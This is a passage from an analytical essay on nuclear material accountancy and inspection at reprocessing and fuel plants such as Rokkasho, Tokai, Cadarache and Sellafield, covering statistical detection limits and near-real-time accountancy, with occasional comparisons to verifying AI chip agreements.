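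Cipiti and colleagues studied an instrument called hiRX that might offer both. It uses curved optics to illuminate a tiny sample with X-rays of a single wavelength and to pick out the X-rays that one chosen element emits in response. In 2012 they expected it to measure plutonium to within 0.1% at both the input and the output of a plant, six or seven times better than the routine method for dissolved fuel. They also ran a computer model of a reprocessing plant and concluded that hiRX might significantly improve the detection of slow diversions. The instrument then existed only in the laboratory. Its developers were still building a field prototype, and the recent tests had used imitation fuel solutions.

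The operator has to measure the volume in the tank and take a representative sample, and better laboratory analysis doesn't reduce the errors in either step. Under the 2022 target values for a new plant, the systematic errors for these two steps are 0.1% and 0.2%. Together they amount to 18 kg on a throughput of 8,000 kg, even if the laboratory makes no error. A loss would then have to reach 59 kg for inspectors to be 95% sure of detecting it.

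The most accurate gauges at Rokkasho can measure the level in a tank to within 0.05%. If that error were the same for every batch, it would add up to 4 kg over a year, already more than the 2.4 kg that inspectors could tolerate for the whole balance. To reduce the balance's total error to that limit, which is 0.03%, the operator would have to improve every step roughly tenfold, including the sampling, which a better analyser would not improve.

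A well-run Rokkasho might have a sigma of 20 or 30 kg instead of 80, but an annual balance would still be very unlikely to reveal the loss of 8 kg. Lovett agreed that one balance a year would probably not be enough. He thought that safeguards at large plants could still be effective if operators also calculated a balance every few days, and that by 1990 the remaining obstacles were mostly political.

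### What the inspectors added

The people who designed the safeguards at Rokkasho knew that measurements would not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity at a commercial plant. Ehinger and Johnson write that this was "always recognized". Japan and the IAEA therefore supplemented accountancy with containment and surveillance, including more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, and gave inspectors ways to check that the plant was running as its operator had declared.

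The system follows fuel through the plant. Twelve cameras watch the storage pools from above, and six underwater cameras check that transport casks leave empty. Radiation detectors in the unloading canals show whether a fuel assembly is going in or out. Instruments in the cell walls then track each assembly until a machine cuts it up. Until that point, inspectors are still doing item accounting, which means they count whole assemblies.

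Once acid has dissolved the fuel, inspectors have to track it as a liquid. Monitors on 92 vessels continuously record the level and density of the solution. Inspectors own and control the monitors on the 12 most important vessels and share the other 80. When the level falls in one tank, it should rise by a corresponding amount in the next, so an undeclared transfer would leave a mismatch. This is a different kind of check from the annual balance. Inspectors may be able to use it to detect that some solution went where it should not have gone, but they can't use it to determine how much plutonium the plant should contain to within 8 kg.

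Other instruments check the waste, where it would otherwise be convenient to hide plutonium. They count neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and inspectors use the ratio of plutonium to curium to estimate how much plutonium is in the leftover metal cladding. The method assumes that the ratio is the same in the cladding as in the dissolved fuel, which specialists were still debating when Ehinger and Johnson wrote. For waste that the plant has melted into glass, the detectors also confirm that the canister is full and contains no liquid.

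The inspectors can visit agreed areas at short notice, take random samples and look at selected operating records. Ehinger and Johnson also want the operator to declare in advance what the waste streams should contain, including traces of neptunium, americium and curium. If the operator ran the process differently than declared, the composition of the waste might change even though the plutonium figures looked normal.

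Samples go to a laboratory at the site, so they don't all have to be sent to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. A separate system tracks the sample bottles and confirms that the liquid comes from the right vessel. Seals, tamper-evident enclosures and encryption protect equipment and data when no inspector is present.

Inspectors did much of their work before the plant handled any spent fuel. They traced important pipes and recorded the layout of cells that nobody would be able to enter later, using a laser scanner developed for the purpose at a European Commission laboratory. They picked slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels as important for safeguards and helped calibrate them. For the most important vessels, they inspected three complete calibration runs.

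These checks also found a serious but unintentional fault. The operator had fitted sheaths around the measuring tubes in the tank where the plant makes its first accurate measurement of plutonium. Air bubbles collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. The operator cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request, at considerable cost. If nobody had noticed the fault, every batch entering the plant would have been measured wrongly.

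A thief has to get the plutonium out of the building as well as hide its loss in the accounts. Cameras, seals and tank monitors make it harder to remove the plutonium without leaving a trace. The difficulty of removing it also varies greatly with the stage of the process. Early on, 8 kg of plutonium is spread through thousands of litres of intensely radioactive liquid, while near the end it may be in only 30 or 40 litres.

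They also make lying harder. At WAK, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The operator owned the charts and could in principle have falsified them, but Ehinger and Johnson point out that falsifying so many charts consistently would have taken great effort. Rokkasho's inspectors can compare far more records, including some from instruments that the operator doesn't control.

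Nobody has put a convincing number on what these measures add. Inspectors can calculate a 94% chance that the material balance would miss a loss of 8 kg, but they have no comparable figure for the chance that a corrupt operator would forget a camera or fail to match two tank levels, because that depends on the operator's plan and on how well the inspectors know the plant. Lyman observed in 2005 that none of the status reports he had seen on Rokkasho's safeguards claimed that they could meet the IAEA's detection goals. He took this, along with some private communications, as a strong sign that the agency was not convinced. That is indirect evidence from a critic, but Ehinger and Johnson, who were much more sympathetic to the project, wrote in 2009 of its "anticipated success" and did not claim that it met the goals either.

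### Cost, shared equipment and trust

Kuperman and colleagues accept that cameras and seals are useful but deny that they can replace better accounting. A reprocessing plant has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that inspectors cannot watch or seal them all. Ehinger and Johnson concede that inspectors could not verify every relevant feature of Rokkasho's design and had to set priorities. A material balance covers even the routes that nobody thought to watch with a camera, but at this scale it is too imprecise to reveal a small loss.

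The system was also expensive, and an attempt to save money partly backfired. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries and two international bodies met in a forum called LASCAR to work out how to safeguard large reprocessing plants. They preferred independent instruments for the IAEA but thought shared ones might sometimes be unavoidable because money and space were limited. At Rokkasho, much of the equipment was shared. Most of it had few built-in protections against tampering, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper if the IAEA had owned and controlled the equipment from the start. They recommend separate instruments for the operator, the State and the IAEA wherever possible.

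Sharing equipment can also let the operator see the inspectors' measurements before declaring its own and adjust the declaration to match. The IAEA must therefore withhold its data until the operator has reported, even when both sets of figures come from the same device. Data centre owners might well offer their own monitoring systems to inspectors to save money, and a chip agreement that accepted the offer would need the same rule.

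Lyman's main example of a bad compromise is the laboratory, which he says the IAEA must share with the plant's operator, making tampering possible. Ehinger and Johnson, and Cipiti and colleagues, say the IAEA shares it with the Japanese State. The difference matters much more if the worry is an operator acting alone than if it is the State. Ehinger and Johnson require procedures that let each user of the laboratory reach independent results, and safeguards against the State and the operator working together to defeat the system.

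Lyman's deeper objection is that even the most sophisticated system would probably fail if the State were hostile, which he argues is the case that matters most. He quotes members of the team that developed Rokkasho's safeguards, who named "the open and full cooperation between all parties" as the most important factor in their success. Japan paid for a large part of the LASCAR forum and shared the cost of the project with the IAEA and the plant's operator. The operator also sent an expert to work with the agency's staff in Vienna.

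Rokkasho shows only what inspectors can build when the host country is willing. But if Japan locked inspectors out or switched off the monitors, other governments would know within days that something was wrong, although they would not know how much plutonium was missing. A State that keeps cooperating in public while it looks for gaps in the system is a harder case, and there the inspectors' independence matters more than the number of cameras they have.

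Commercial secrecy can widen the gaps. Kuperman and colleagues recall that in 2004 Brazil hid large parts of its enrichment plant at Resende behind walls and coverings, saying it needed to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement later that year. The authors find the episode telling because they regard Brazil as a responsible member of the international community. An honest State with valuable technology may, for a while, behave much like one with something to hide. The owners of advanced AI data centres have at least as many secrets to protect.

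Kuperman and colleagues also criticise the IAEA's practice of relaxing inspections at declared plants once it has concluded that a State has no secret nuclear facilities. The reasoning is that stolen material would be of little use without a secret place to turn it into a weapon. But this assumes that the IAEA has found every such place and that nobody will ship the plutonium to another country. If either assumption is wrong, inspectors will have eased their checks at the kind of plant where the material balance is already least informative.

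## What a discrepancy can consist of

In most of the large discrepancies that have been explained, the missing plutonium was still in the plant or its waste, in places where nobody had measured it well, and it took years to establish this. The calculations so far have left out this possibility, treating measurement error as the only innocent reason for a balance not to close.

### What sigma-MUF leaves out

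The MUF for any period is the sum of everything that can separate the books from the measured stock:

MUF = random error + systematic error + growth in holdup + material missed in waste and scrap + recording mistakes + accidental loss + theft or diversion

Sigma-MUF describes the likely size of the first two terms only, because it is calculated from the standard errors of the measurements that were made. If 5 kg of unmeasured plutonium settles in the pipework during a year, MUF rises by 5 kg and sigma-MUF stays the same.

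Holdup is material that stays in the equipment when the operator empties it for stocktaking. In a fuel factory, powder clings to surfaces and collects in cracks and corners. In a reprocessing plant, solution remains in pipes, pumps and evaporators. Ehinger and Johnson say operators can only estimate how much solution remains there from the plant's flows and design, or infer it from measurements in connected vessels.

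MUF depends on how much the holdup changes, not on how much there is. If 5 kg is stuck at the start of a period and 5 kg at the end, both stocktakings omit it and the omissions cancel. If the holdup grows by 2 kg a year, MUF shows an apparent loss of 2 kg every year. When workers clean the equipment, the plutonium returns to the measured stock and MUF shows a gain. Sometimes they have to take the plant apart to find the missing material. At Dounreay in Scotland, where the accounts had shown discrepancies for many years, workers dismantling an old fuel factory found 2.29 kg of highly enriched uranium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, some of it was in ventilation ducts.

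Even when the operator measures waste and scrap, the stated errors may be far too small. Press reports in the mid-1990s put the plutonium in fuel scrap at Tokai at between 100 and 150 kg. The IAEA's standard for measuring scrap was an error of 4%, but Lyman reports that a neutron counter built for the purpose achieved only 10 to 50% on heavily contaminated scrap, because moisture and light elements produce extra neutrons. On 150 kg, an error of 4% is 6 kg, 10% is 15 kg and 50% is 75 kg. An analyst who relied on the standard figure would mistake ordinary measurement error for an alarming loss. With an error of 10%, a loss would have to reach about 49 kg, or six significant quantities, for inspectors to be 95% sure of detecting it.

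The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap chemically so that a laboratory could analyse it accurately, and in 1998 the two agreed on a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform. Purification is not always necessary. *Evaluation Report for Sludge Measurement by Nondestructive Assay* (Tanigawa, Seya and colleagues, 2025) describes sludge from a plutonium conversion plant at Tokai that was so uneven that a small sample was a poor guide to the rest, which gave laboratory analysis an error of about 24%. Combining the same type of neutron counter with gamma-ray measurements reduced the error to 6.5%.

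Recording mistakes can be large too, though they are usually easier to correct. In October 2001 the Japanese government published a figure for the plutonium in the country's spent fuel, and three weeks later it raised the total to 81.5 tonnes because officials had left out an entire storage pool at Fukushima Daiichi (Cabinet Office and two ministries, 2001). In Britain, operators' accounts for 2025 contained about 500,000 lines of data. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also notes in its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* that records at British sites differ from the reports it sends to the IAEA because the two follow different rules. A chip registry with several national formats could have similar discrepancies.

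The last two terms are real losses. An accident can remove material from the process without anyone noticing, as when solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a pipe at Sellafield's Thorp plant in 2004 and 2005. Theft changes the balance in the same way as a leak or a clogged pipe, so inspectors can identify the cause only by finding the plutonium or by using evidence from outside the balance.

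### The gloveboxes at Tokai

The clearest case of holdup occurred at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, a factory at Tokai that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Its workers handle the oxide powder inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Soon after the plant started up in 1988, they noticed that an unusual amount of plutonium was sticking to the equipment. The operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to design a system that measured the holdup without opening the gloveboxes.

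By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. The measuring system had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, partly because of biases. Suppose all 69 kg was in the gloveboxes. If the 15% was one standard error, it came to about 10 kg, and inspectors who wanted 95% confidence had to allow for an error of 17 kg. If it was two standard errors, they had to allow for 8.5 kg. Either way, the IAEA could not use these measurements to rule out the diversion of 8 kg.

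The agency therefore wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the plutonium and have a laboratory analyse it. PNC resisted, and Lyman says the dispute stayed unresolved until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. By his account, PNC then agreed to shut the plant down, recover the plutonium and install equipment that would trap less of it. The work cost $100 million.

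In November 1996 PNC announced that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg. The clean-out had therefore accounted for at least 59 kg, which is strong evidence that most of the 69 kg had been in the equipment all along. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that PNC did not claim to have reduced the MUF below 8 kg. The balance alone still could not exclude the loss of one bomb's worth. Kuperman and colleagues also contrast the two years PNC took after the publicity with the IAEA's detection goal at the time, which was one month.

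Holdup continued to affect Japan's accounts. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) obtained figures for 2004 with the help of a member of parliament and published them in *Data: Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*. The account for fuel fabrication showed an apparent gain of 11.8 kg of plutonium that year. Most of it had stuck to glovebox equipment over time, and new instruments could finally measure it. After recording it, the operator moved it to the account for stored waste.

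### The 206 kg at the reprocessing plant

In January 2003 Japan announced a larger discrepancy at the reprocessing plant on the same site. According to a news agency report in Dawn, the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected. The ministry in charge denied that anyone could have removed plutonium illegally.

The 206 kg was a shipper-receiver difference, not a MUF. *Improvements in Material Accountancy at the Tokai Reprocessing Facility* (Japan's science ministry, 2003) defines this as the amount of plutonium that power stations calculated was in their spent fuel, minus the amount that the plant measured after dissolving the fuel. A power station estimates the plutonium in its fuel with a computer model of the reactor, so the difference includes any error in the model. It also includes the effects of anything that happened to the plutonium before the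 plant first measured it accurately.

The ministry worked through the causes with the IAEA and the operator, and in April 2003 it published a final breakdown:

| Part | Plutonium, kg | What the figure rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid waste | 106 | Improved analysis of the waste tanks, and an estimate for waste already turned into glass |
| Radioactive decay | 29 | Decay before the first measurement, which the accounts had not deducted until 1994 |
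| Metal cladding and similar waste | 12 | Neutron measurements with an instrument developed with Los Alamos |
| Remainder | 59 | No separate measurement; the ministry attributed it to errors in measurement and calculation |

Most of the plutonium in the liquid waste got there by a route that the accounts had missed. Filters caught particles of fuel that had not dissolved. When workers washed the filters, the washings went straight to the tanks for highly radioactive waste, bypassing the tank where the plant measured incoming plutonium. The ministry found 94 kg of plutonium in the waste tanks and calculated that another 17 kg had already gone to the plant that turns waste into glass. The total was 110 kg after rounding. About 4 kg of this had passed through the measuring tank, so the other 106 kg had bypassed it.

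Lyman doubted that anyone could know these quantities so precisely. His objection is strongest for the liquid waste. The ministry stated no margin of error, and a 10% error in the 106 kg would exceed one significant quantity. The decay figure is probably the most reliable because plutonium-241 decays at a known rate, but it also depends on how much of that isotope the fuel originally contained. The neutron measurements of the cladding, like those at Rokkasho, require an assumption about how the waste compares with the dissolved fuel.

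The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of the plutonium the plant had processed. Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of Tokai's past records found biases specific to each type of reactor, which independently supports blaming part of the difference on the reactor models. Such a bias could easily add up over 25 years. The IAEA has since adopted a way of evaluating these differences at Tokai that uses data from the fuel's manufacturer and the reprocessing plant instead of reactor calculations. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't physically account for the 59 kg, which is more than seven significant quantities.

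The IAEA accepted the corrected figures and saw no sign of diversion. According to the ministry, the IAEA also based that judgement on seals and cameras, inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits to look for undeclared activity. The ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long and promised to respond faster to similar problems.

Plants can have a much smaller MUF where the plutonium is in clean solutions and there are few of the difficult wastes. The Tokai plant separated 259 kg in 2004 and had a MUF of 1.0 kg. A breakdown that CNIC published for Rokkasho in 2007, when the plant was running tests, appears to show a MUF of 1.3 kg in a year when it separated 1,880 kg. That account covered only the part of the plant from separation onwards, so it left out the stage where workers cut up and dissolve the fuel, which is where Tokai had lost track of its 106 kg.

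### Cadarache

A plant at Cadarache in France, which made mixed-oxide fuel under Euratom's supervision until 2004, had difficulties like Japan's. In 2002 Euratom reported that it had found "an unacceptable amount" of unaccounted-for plutonium there. Euratom took until 2004 to accept the explanation that inspectors and the operator had used different measuring techniques and that old records described some materials poorly. Kuperman and colleagues reasonably ask why old records would have caused a problem only in 2002.

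When the plant closed, its operator, Areva, expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. In October 2009 the French Atomic Energy Commission announced that it had already collected 22 kg during dismantling and that the total might reach 39 kg. The nuclear safety authority ordered the work to stop. The underestimate could therefore be as large as 31 kg, or just under four significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues describe it as almost five, but that is the projected total.

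The plutonium was inside the plant, so the discovery is evidence of a bad estimate, not of theft. But an estimate that low could have hidden a theft. If the projection was right, someone who knew the true amount could have taken 31 kg from the gloveboxes, and the dismantling crew would still have found the 8 kg everyone expected. A State that had diverted plutonium could also blame holdup, as honest operators do, and inspectors might not be able to disprove the claim until the plant was dismantled.

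### Which plant at Sellafield?

In February 2005 Britain announced that 29.6 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at Sellafield. The Irish Times reported at the time, in *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK*, that the figure came from an annual check of all Britain's civil nuclear installations and applied to the Sellafield site in the financial year 2003/04. Kuperman and colleagues say it came from an audit of the site's mixed-oxide fuel plant, which is almost certainly a mistake. In 2005 Lyman, one of Kuperman's co-authors, had described the check as an audit of Sellafield.

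The amount of plutonium also suggests that the discrepancy arose in reprocessing. BNFL, which ran the site, told Hopkins of the news site edie that the discrepancy was about 0.5% of throughput. This implies a throughput of roughly 6 tonnes, which seems a lot for a fuel factory that had opened only in 2001. *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant* (Ball, 2005) also linked the figure to reprocessing. A UK Parliament briefing lists two reprocessing plants at Sellafield, Magnox and Thorp, but the published total of 29.6 kg is not broken down by plant. The leak at Thorp began too late to explain any of the discrepancy.

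British officials correctly said the figure was within international standards, but that was not very reassuring. If the whole site were a single plant with a standard error of 1%, sigma-MUF would be about 59 kg and the alarm threshold 97 kg, so a discrepancy three times as large would also have been below it. Officials had no evidence of a real loss, but unlike PNC, they had not recovered the plutonium.

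Larger discrepancies have followed. Britain has published its figures every year since 1977, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1994). The table below shows the figures for Sellafield's plutonium. It follows the IAEA's convention, in which an apparent loss is positive, whereas official British tables give it a minus sign. The figures come from ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17* and the editions for 2018/19 through 2022/23.

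| Year | MUF, kg of plutonium |
|---|---|
| 2016/17 | +38.2 |
| 2018/19 | +38.5 |
| 2019/20 | +2.1 |
| 2020/21 | −16.8 |
| 2021/22 | +2.9 |
| 2022/23 | +25.2 |

Over the five years from 2018/19, the apparent losses exceed the apparent gain by about 52 kg. Commenting on the 2016/17 figures, ONR said that measurement uncertainty had been the main source of such differences and that the figures showed no evidence of a leak, diversion or theft. ONR's *Nuclear Materials Balance* adds that Britain relies on separate measures to detect theft, such as restricted access and radiation monitors at plant exits. But the tables include neither sigma-MUF nor throughput, so outsiders cannot tell whether a MUF of 38 kg was routine or extraordinary. Random errors would tend to cancel over several years, but a persistent bias, growing holdup or repeated theft would not.

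Closing the old plants partly tests whether holdup caused some of the past losses. If it did, cleaning the equipment should recover plutonium that then appears in the accounts as a gain. This may already be happening in the Magnox reprocessing area, where the accounts changed from a loss to a gain during clean-out. ONR's *Sellafield* (2026) reports that inspectors who examined the figures in November 2025 found the company was no longer assessing the difference quantitatively, although its own procedures required it to. Without that assessment, it is hard to know whether the gain is as large as it should be. If workers recovered 20 kg of old holdup and someone took 8 kg, the books would still show a gain of 12 kg. ONR classed the lapse as a minor shortfall and told the company to either do the analysis or justify not doing it.

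## Near-real-time accountancy

Several of these discrepancies grew for years before anyone explained them. Even when an annual balance detects a theft, it may do so eleven months later. Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) shortens this delay by having the operator calculate a material balance every few days or weeks while the plant is running. Analysts then test the sequence of results for signs of a loss.

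### Taking stock of a running plant

For a conventional stocktaking, the operator stops the process and flushes the plutonium into tanks that can be measured. Doing this every ten days would leave little time for reprocessing. Near-real-time accountancy is possible because most of the plutonium is already in tanks while the plant runs. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) summarises findings by specialists from Japan, the United States and West Germany who studied a design for a plant that would process 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year. Of the 555 kg of plutonium in the process, 525 kg was in about 25 buffer tanks, which hold solution between steps. The other 30 kg was in equipment such as the extraction columns (tall vessels where plutonium passes from acid into a solvent) and the evaporator.

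The operator first chooses a cut-off time, the moment to which every figure in the balance refers, and then measures the volume and plutonium concentration in each buffer tank. Gupta's workshop wanted each measurement to take less time than the solution spends in the tank, typically 8 to 24 hours, so that inspectors could still check it.

It is harder to measure what is inside the columns while they are running, so the operator estimates their contents from the flows and concentrations going in and out. The operator then calculates MUF with the usual subtraction, which cancels any error that is the same in every estimate, just as it cancels constant holdup.

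### A sudden loss and a slow one

Suppose that Rokkasho ran at its full 8,000 kg a year and the operator struck 36 balances, one every ten days. About 222 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in each period. If the flow measurements have a standard error of 1%, they contribute 2.2 kg. Suppose also that the process holds 400 kg, and that each stocktaking has a random standard error of 0.5%, or 2 kg. Then

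sigma-MUF = √(2.2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.6 kg

With a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of 12 kg, compared with 263 kg for the annual balance. Using the same assumptions for other periods gives:

| Length of period | Throughput, kg | Sigma-MUF, kg | Loss detectable with 95% probability, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 | 80 | 263 |
| 30 days | 667 | 7.2 | 24 |
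| 10 days | 222 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 5 days | 111 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 1 day | 22 | 2.8 | 9.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from moving to monthly or ten-day balances. By then the flow error is small, and most of the remaining error comes from the two stocktakings. Even an operator who calculated a balance every hour could not get much below 9.3 kg without measuring the stock more accurately.

The columns hold a small share of the plutonium but can add substantially to the uncertainty in the material balance. Gupta's workshop assumed that the 30 kg in the equipment stayed constant or fluctuated by about 10%. If that fluctuation added a standard error of 3 kg to each stocktaking, sigma-MUF for ten days would rise to 5.6 kg and the detectable loss to 18 kg.

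Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If each balance had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator would have to explain nearly two a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at about 5%, inspectors would have to raise the threshold for each balance from 5.9 kg to about 10.7 kg. The detectable loss would then be about 17 kg, and the chance of catching someone who took 8 kg within a single period would fall from 72% to 22%.

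A thief could take the same 8 kg in 36 equal parts. Each balance would be short by 0.22 kg, or 6% of its sigma, and the chance that it raised an alarm would rise only from 5% to 5.7%. Adding the 36 balances together doesn't help if the flow error is systematic and lasts all year, because the errors add up to 80 kg and the chance of detecting the loss is 6%, the same as with one annual balance.

If the operator instead recalibrated every instrument before each balance, and the new calibrations were independent, sigma-MUF for the year would fall to 13.6 kg. That would be unusually low for a plant of this size, but the chance of detecting the slow theft would still be only about one in seven.

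### Why successive balances are correlated

The 36 results share errors, so analysts cannot treat them as independent evidence. A low reading at a stocktaking makes one MUF too high and the next too low, so neighbouring balances tend to err in opposite directions. A systematic error in measuring flows instead pushes every balance in the same direction.

Let v be the variance of one stocktaking, and b the variance that the systematic flow error adds to each balance. The covariance, which measures how far two results tend to move together, is then

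neighbouring balances: b − v

all other pairs: b

In the Rokkasho example, b is about 5 and v is 4. The variance of each balance is b + 2v, or 13, so the correlation is 1/13 (0.08) between neighbouring balances and 5/13 (0.38) between other pairs. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) gives similar values, 0.13 and 0.41, for a model plant with a throughput of 10 tonnes of plutonium a year.

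In their figures, a shared error accumulates quickly. Sigma-MUF was 4 kg for a five-day balance but 154 kg for 60 such balances together. If the operator recalibrated after every period, sigma-MUF for all 60 would be 20.8 kg, and the loss that inspectors could detect with 95% probability would fall from about 508 kg to 68 kg.

### Testing the sequence

The simplest sequential test uses the cumulative MUF, or CUMUF, which is the running total:

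CUMUF(i) = MUF(1) + MUF(2) + … + MUF(i)

Every stocktaking except the first and the latest cancels out of this sum. In the example, the sum's standard error is √(i²b + 2v), which soon grows almost in proportion to the number of balances. Inspectors compare each running total with a threshold based on its standard error, and they set the thresholds to give the overall false alarm probability they want.

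Other tests first remove the correlation. Before each new balance, analysts calculate what MUF they would expect from the earlier ones if nothing was missing. The difference between the actual and expected figures is the MUF residual. Dividing it by its standard error gives a standardised, independently transformed MUF, or SITMUF:

SITMUF(i) = [MUF(i) − expected MUF(i)] ÷ standard error of the residual

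If nothing is missing and the analysts know the measurement errors, the SITMUF values are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

Page's test, which comes from factory quality control, looks for a run of high values. It keeps a score S that starts at zero:

S(i) = the larger of 0 and S(i−1) + SITMUF(i) − k

The allowance k stops ordinary small fluctuations from accumulating. S triggers an alarm when it rises above a chosen limit h. Analysts often keep a second score for runs of low values. Here is the high-value score, with k = 0.5 and h = 4, for six invented balances from the Rokkasho example, in which someone takes 6 kg in each of the fifth and sixth periods.

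| Period | Loss, kg | MUF, kg | CUMUF, kg | SITMUF | Page's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 8.0 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 2.39 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

The second SITMUF shows how the correction works. The correlation between consecutive MUFs is 1/13, so after a first MUF of 4.0 kg, analysts expect a second of 0.3 kg. The actual second MUF is 0.5 kg, which leaves a residual of 0.2 kg. Dividing the residual by its standard error of 3.6 kg gives a SITMUF of 0.05.

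Page's score passes 4 in the sixth period and raises an alarm. With these settings, a false alarm would occur on average about once in 336 balances, or once in nine years. Testing each MUF separately with the same false-alarm rate would require a threshold of 9.9 kg, which none of the six balances reaches. The CUMUF of 24.5 kg is only 1.8 standard errors above zero.

A steady theft, however, looks like a measurement bias. If the thief took the same 12 kg at 2 kg per period from the start, the theft would on average add 0.55 to the first SITMUF but only 0.11 to the sixth, because the earlier shortfalls raise the MUF that analysts expect. The calculation that removes the plant's bias also removes most of the theft's effect.

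### The best test against the worst thief

No test is best for every pattern of loss. Inspectors could give the most weight to the balances that would reveal a diversion if they knew in advance how much would be taken in each period. But the diverter, whether a thief or the State, chooses the pattern and may know which test the inspectors use. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game in which the inspectors choose a test with a fixed false alarm probability, and the diverter divides a fixed total among the periods to make detection as unlikely as possible.

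The diverter's best plan is to take, in each period,

total loss × (covariance of that period's MUF with the whole-period MUF) ÷ (variance of the whole-period MUF)

For 8 kg in the Rokkasho example, this means taking about 227 g in each of the first and last periods and 222 g in each of the others. The best test against this almost even pattern adds all the balances together and ignores the intermediate stocktakings. The sum depends only on how much is missing in total, so the diverter cannot lower the chance of detection by changing the pattern.

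A calculation by Avenhaus and colleagues illustrates the result. In their model plant, a thief takes 19.9 kg over two balance periods. A test of the combined balance has a 95% chance of detecting the theft, however the thief divides it between the periods. A test of the two residuals has a 99.9% chance if the thief takes everything in the second period, but only an 88% chance if the thief takes half in each.

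Frequent balances can still be useful, because the theorem covers only whether inspectors detect a loss by the end of the period, not how soon. A State that took 12 kg in a week could have turned it into bomb parts long before the year's total was available. But the guarantee is very weak at a large plant, because the best test against the worst pattern of loss is the annual balance, which detects a loss of 8 kg only 6% of the time. The same limit would apply to frequently updated chip records if the same error persisted through every update.

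Avenhaus and colleagues also simulated 60 five-day balances in which instruments were never recalibrated. The table gives the chance of detecting a total loss of 50 kg with a CUMUF test and with Page's test on the residuals, each with a 5% false alarm probability over all 60 balances.

| How the thief takes 50 kg | CUMUF test | Page's test on residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over periods 1–40 | 12% | 99.8% |
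| Evenly over periods 11–50 | 7% | 96% |
| In two blocks, periods 10–15 and 35–40 | 9% | 99.9% |
| Evenly over all 60 periods | 9% | 5% |

In the first two rows, the thief takes only 1.25 kg per period, less than a third of sigma-MUF, but Page's test nearly always detects the theft. The constant bias becomes predictable after a number of balances, so a change in the rate of loss is then easy to detect. When the thief never changes the rate, Page's test performs no better than chance. Even a loss of 500 kg spread over all 60 periods has only a 26% chance of detection with Page's test, compared with 90% for the CUMUF test.

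The first row is less encouraging than it looks, because the test detected the end of the theft. The theft began with the first balance, and the alarm came on average after about 50 balances, some ten periods after the thief had stopped and the apparent bias had suddenly disappeared. A State that controlled a plant from its first day could start diverting at once and never stop, leaving no such change to detect. A dishonest employee who arrived later would find it harder to avoid a visible change.

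These results assume that the systematic errors stay exactly constant, that analysts know the variances and covariances, and that the operator reports its data honestly. Avenhaus and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet established how well the residual tests would work if the variances and covariances were wrong. In a real plant, recalibrating an instrument can shift its bias, and a test designed to find changes may then raise a false alarm. A thief who knew about the recalibration might start stealing at that point.

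Avenhaus and colleagues suggest running one test on the cumulative total and another on the residuals, and dividing the permitted false alarms between them. Using many tests at once would produce too many alarms. In more recent Japanese work, Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues simulated a large mixed-oxide fuel factory and expected residuals to be a relatively sensitive indicator of loss (*Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*).

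### Could NRTA reach 8 kg?

Lovett's 1990 article in Physics and Society cites an estimate by Gupta and Bicking that, with measurement errors of 1%, near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) could give credible assurance against a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg over a year. Lovett reasoned that reducing the errors to 0.3% should make the 8 kg goal achievable, though he admitted that the figures would not shrink in exact proportion.

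The weekly figure is plausible, and is more cautious than the 12 kg in the ten-day example. The yearly figure is much harder to defend as a general guarantee. At 8,000 kg a year, even if the 1% flow errors were independent from week to week, they would add up to 11 kg, and the loss detectable with 95% probability would be 36 kg. If the same error persisted all year, the detectable loss would be 263 kg. Gupta and Bicking must therefore have assumed a pattern of loss that is easier to detect than a steady one, a lower standard of detection, or smaller errors in most of the flow.

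Lovett's extrapolation has the same weakness. With a persistent error of 0.3%, a thief who spread the loss evenly could take 79 kg before the chance of detection reached 95%. Lovett was right that frequent balances make reprocessing easier to safeguard, but his case for 8 kg works for fairly sudden losses and for thefts that start or stop partway through the sequence. He wrote that the biggest problem with Page's test might be that it was "too sensitive".

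Plants also record flows, weights and tank levels to control the process, and these readings can be more precise than plutonium measurements. In *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems*, Cipiti used a computer model to test balancing the total liquid or solid around each piece of equipment every four hours. The measurement errors could be as low as 0.1%. In one simulation, someone removed 8 kg of plutonium from a tank over 1,600 hours by drawing off 0.1% of the solution, and the test raised an alarm well before half of the 8 kg was gone.

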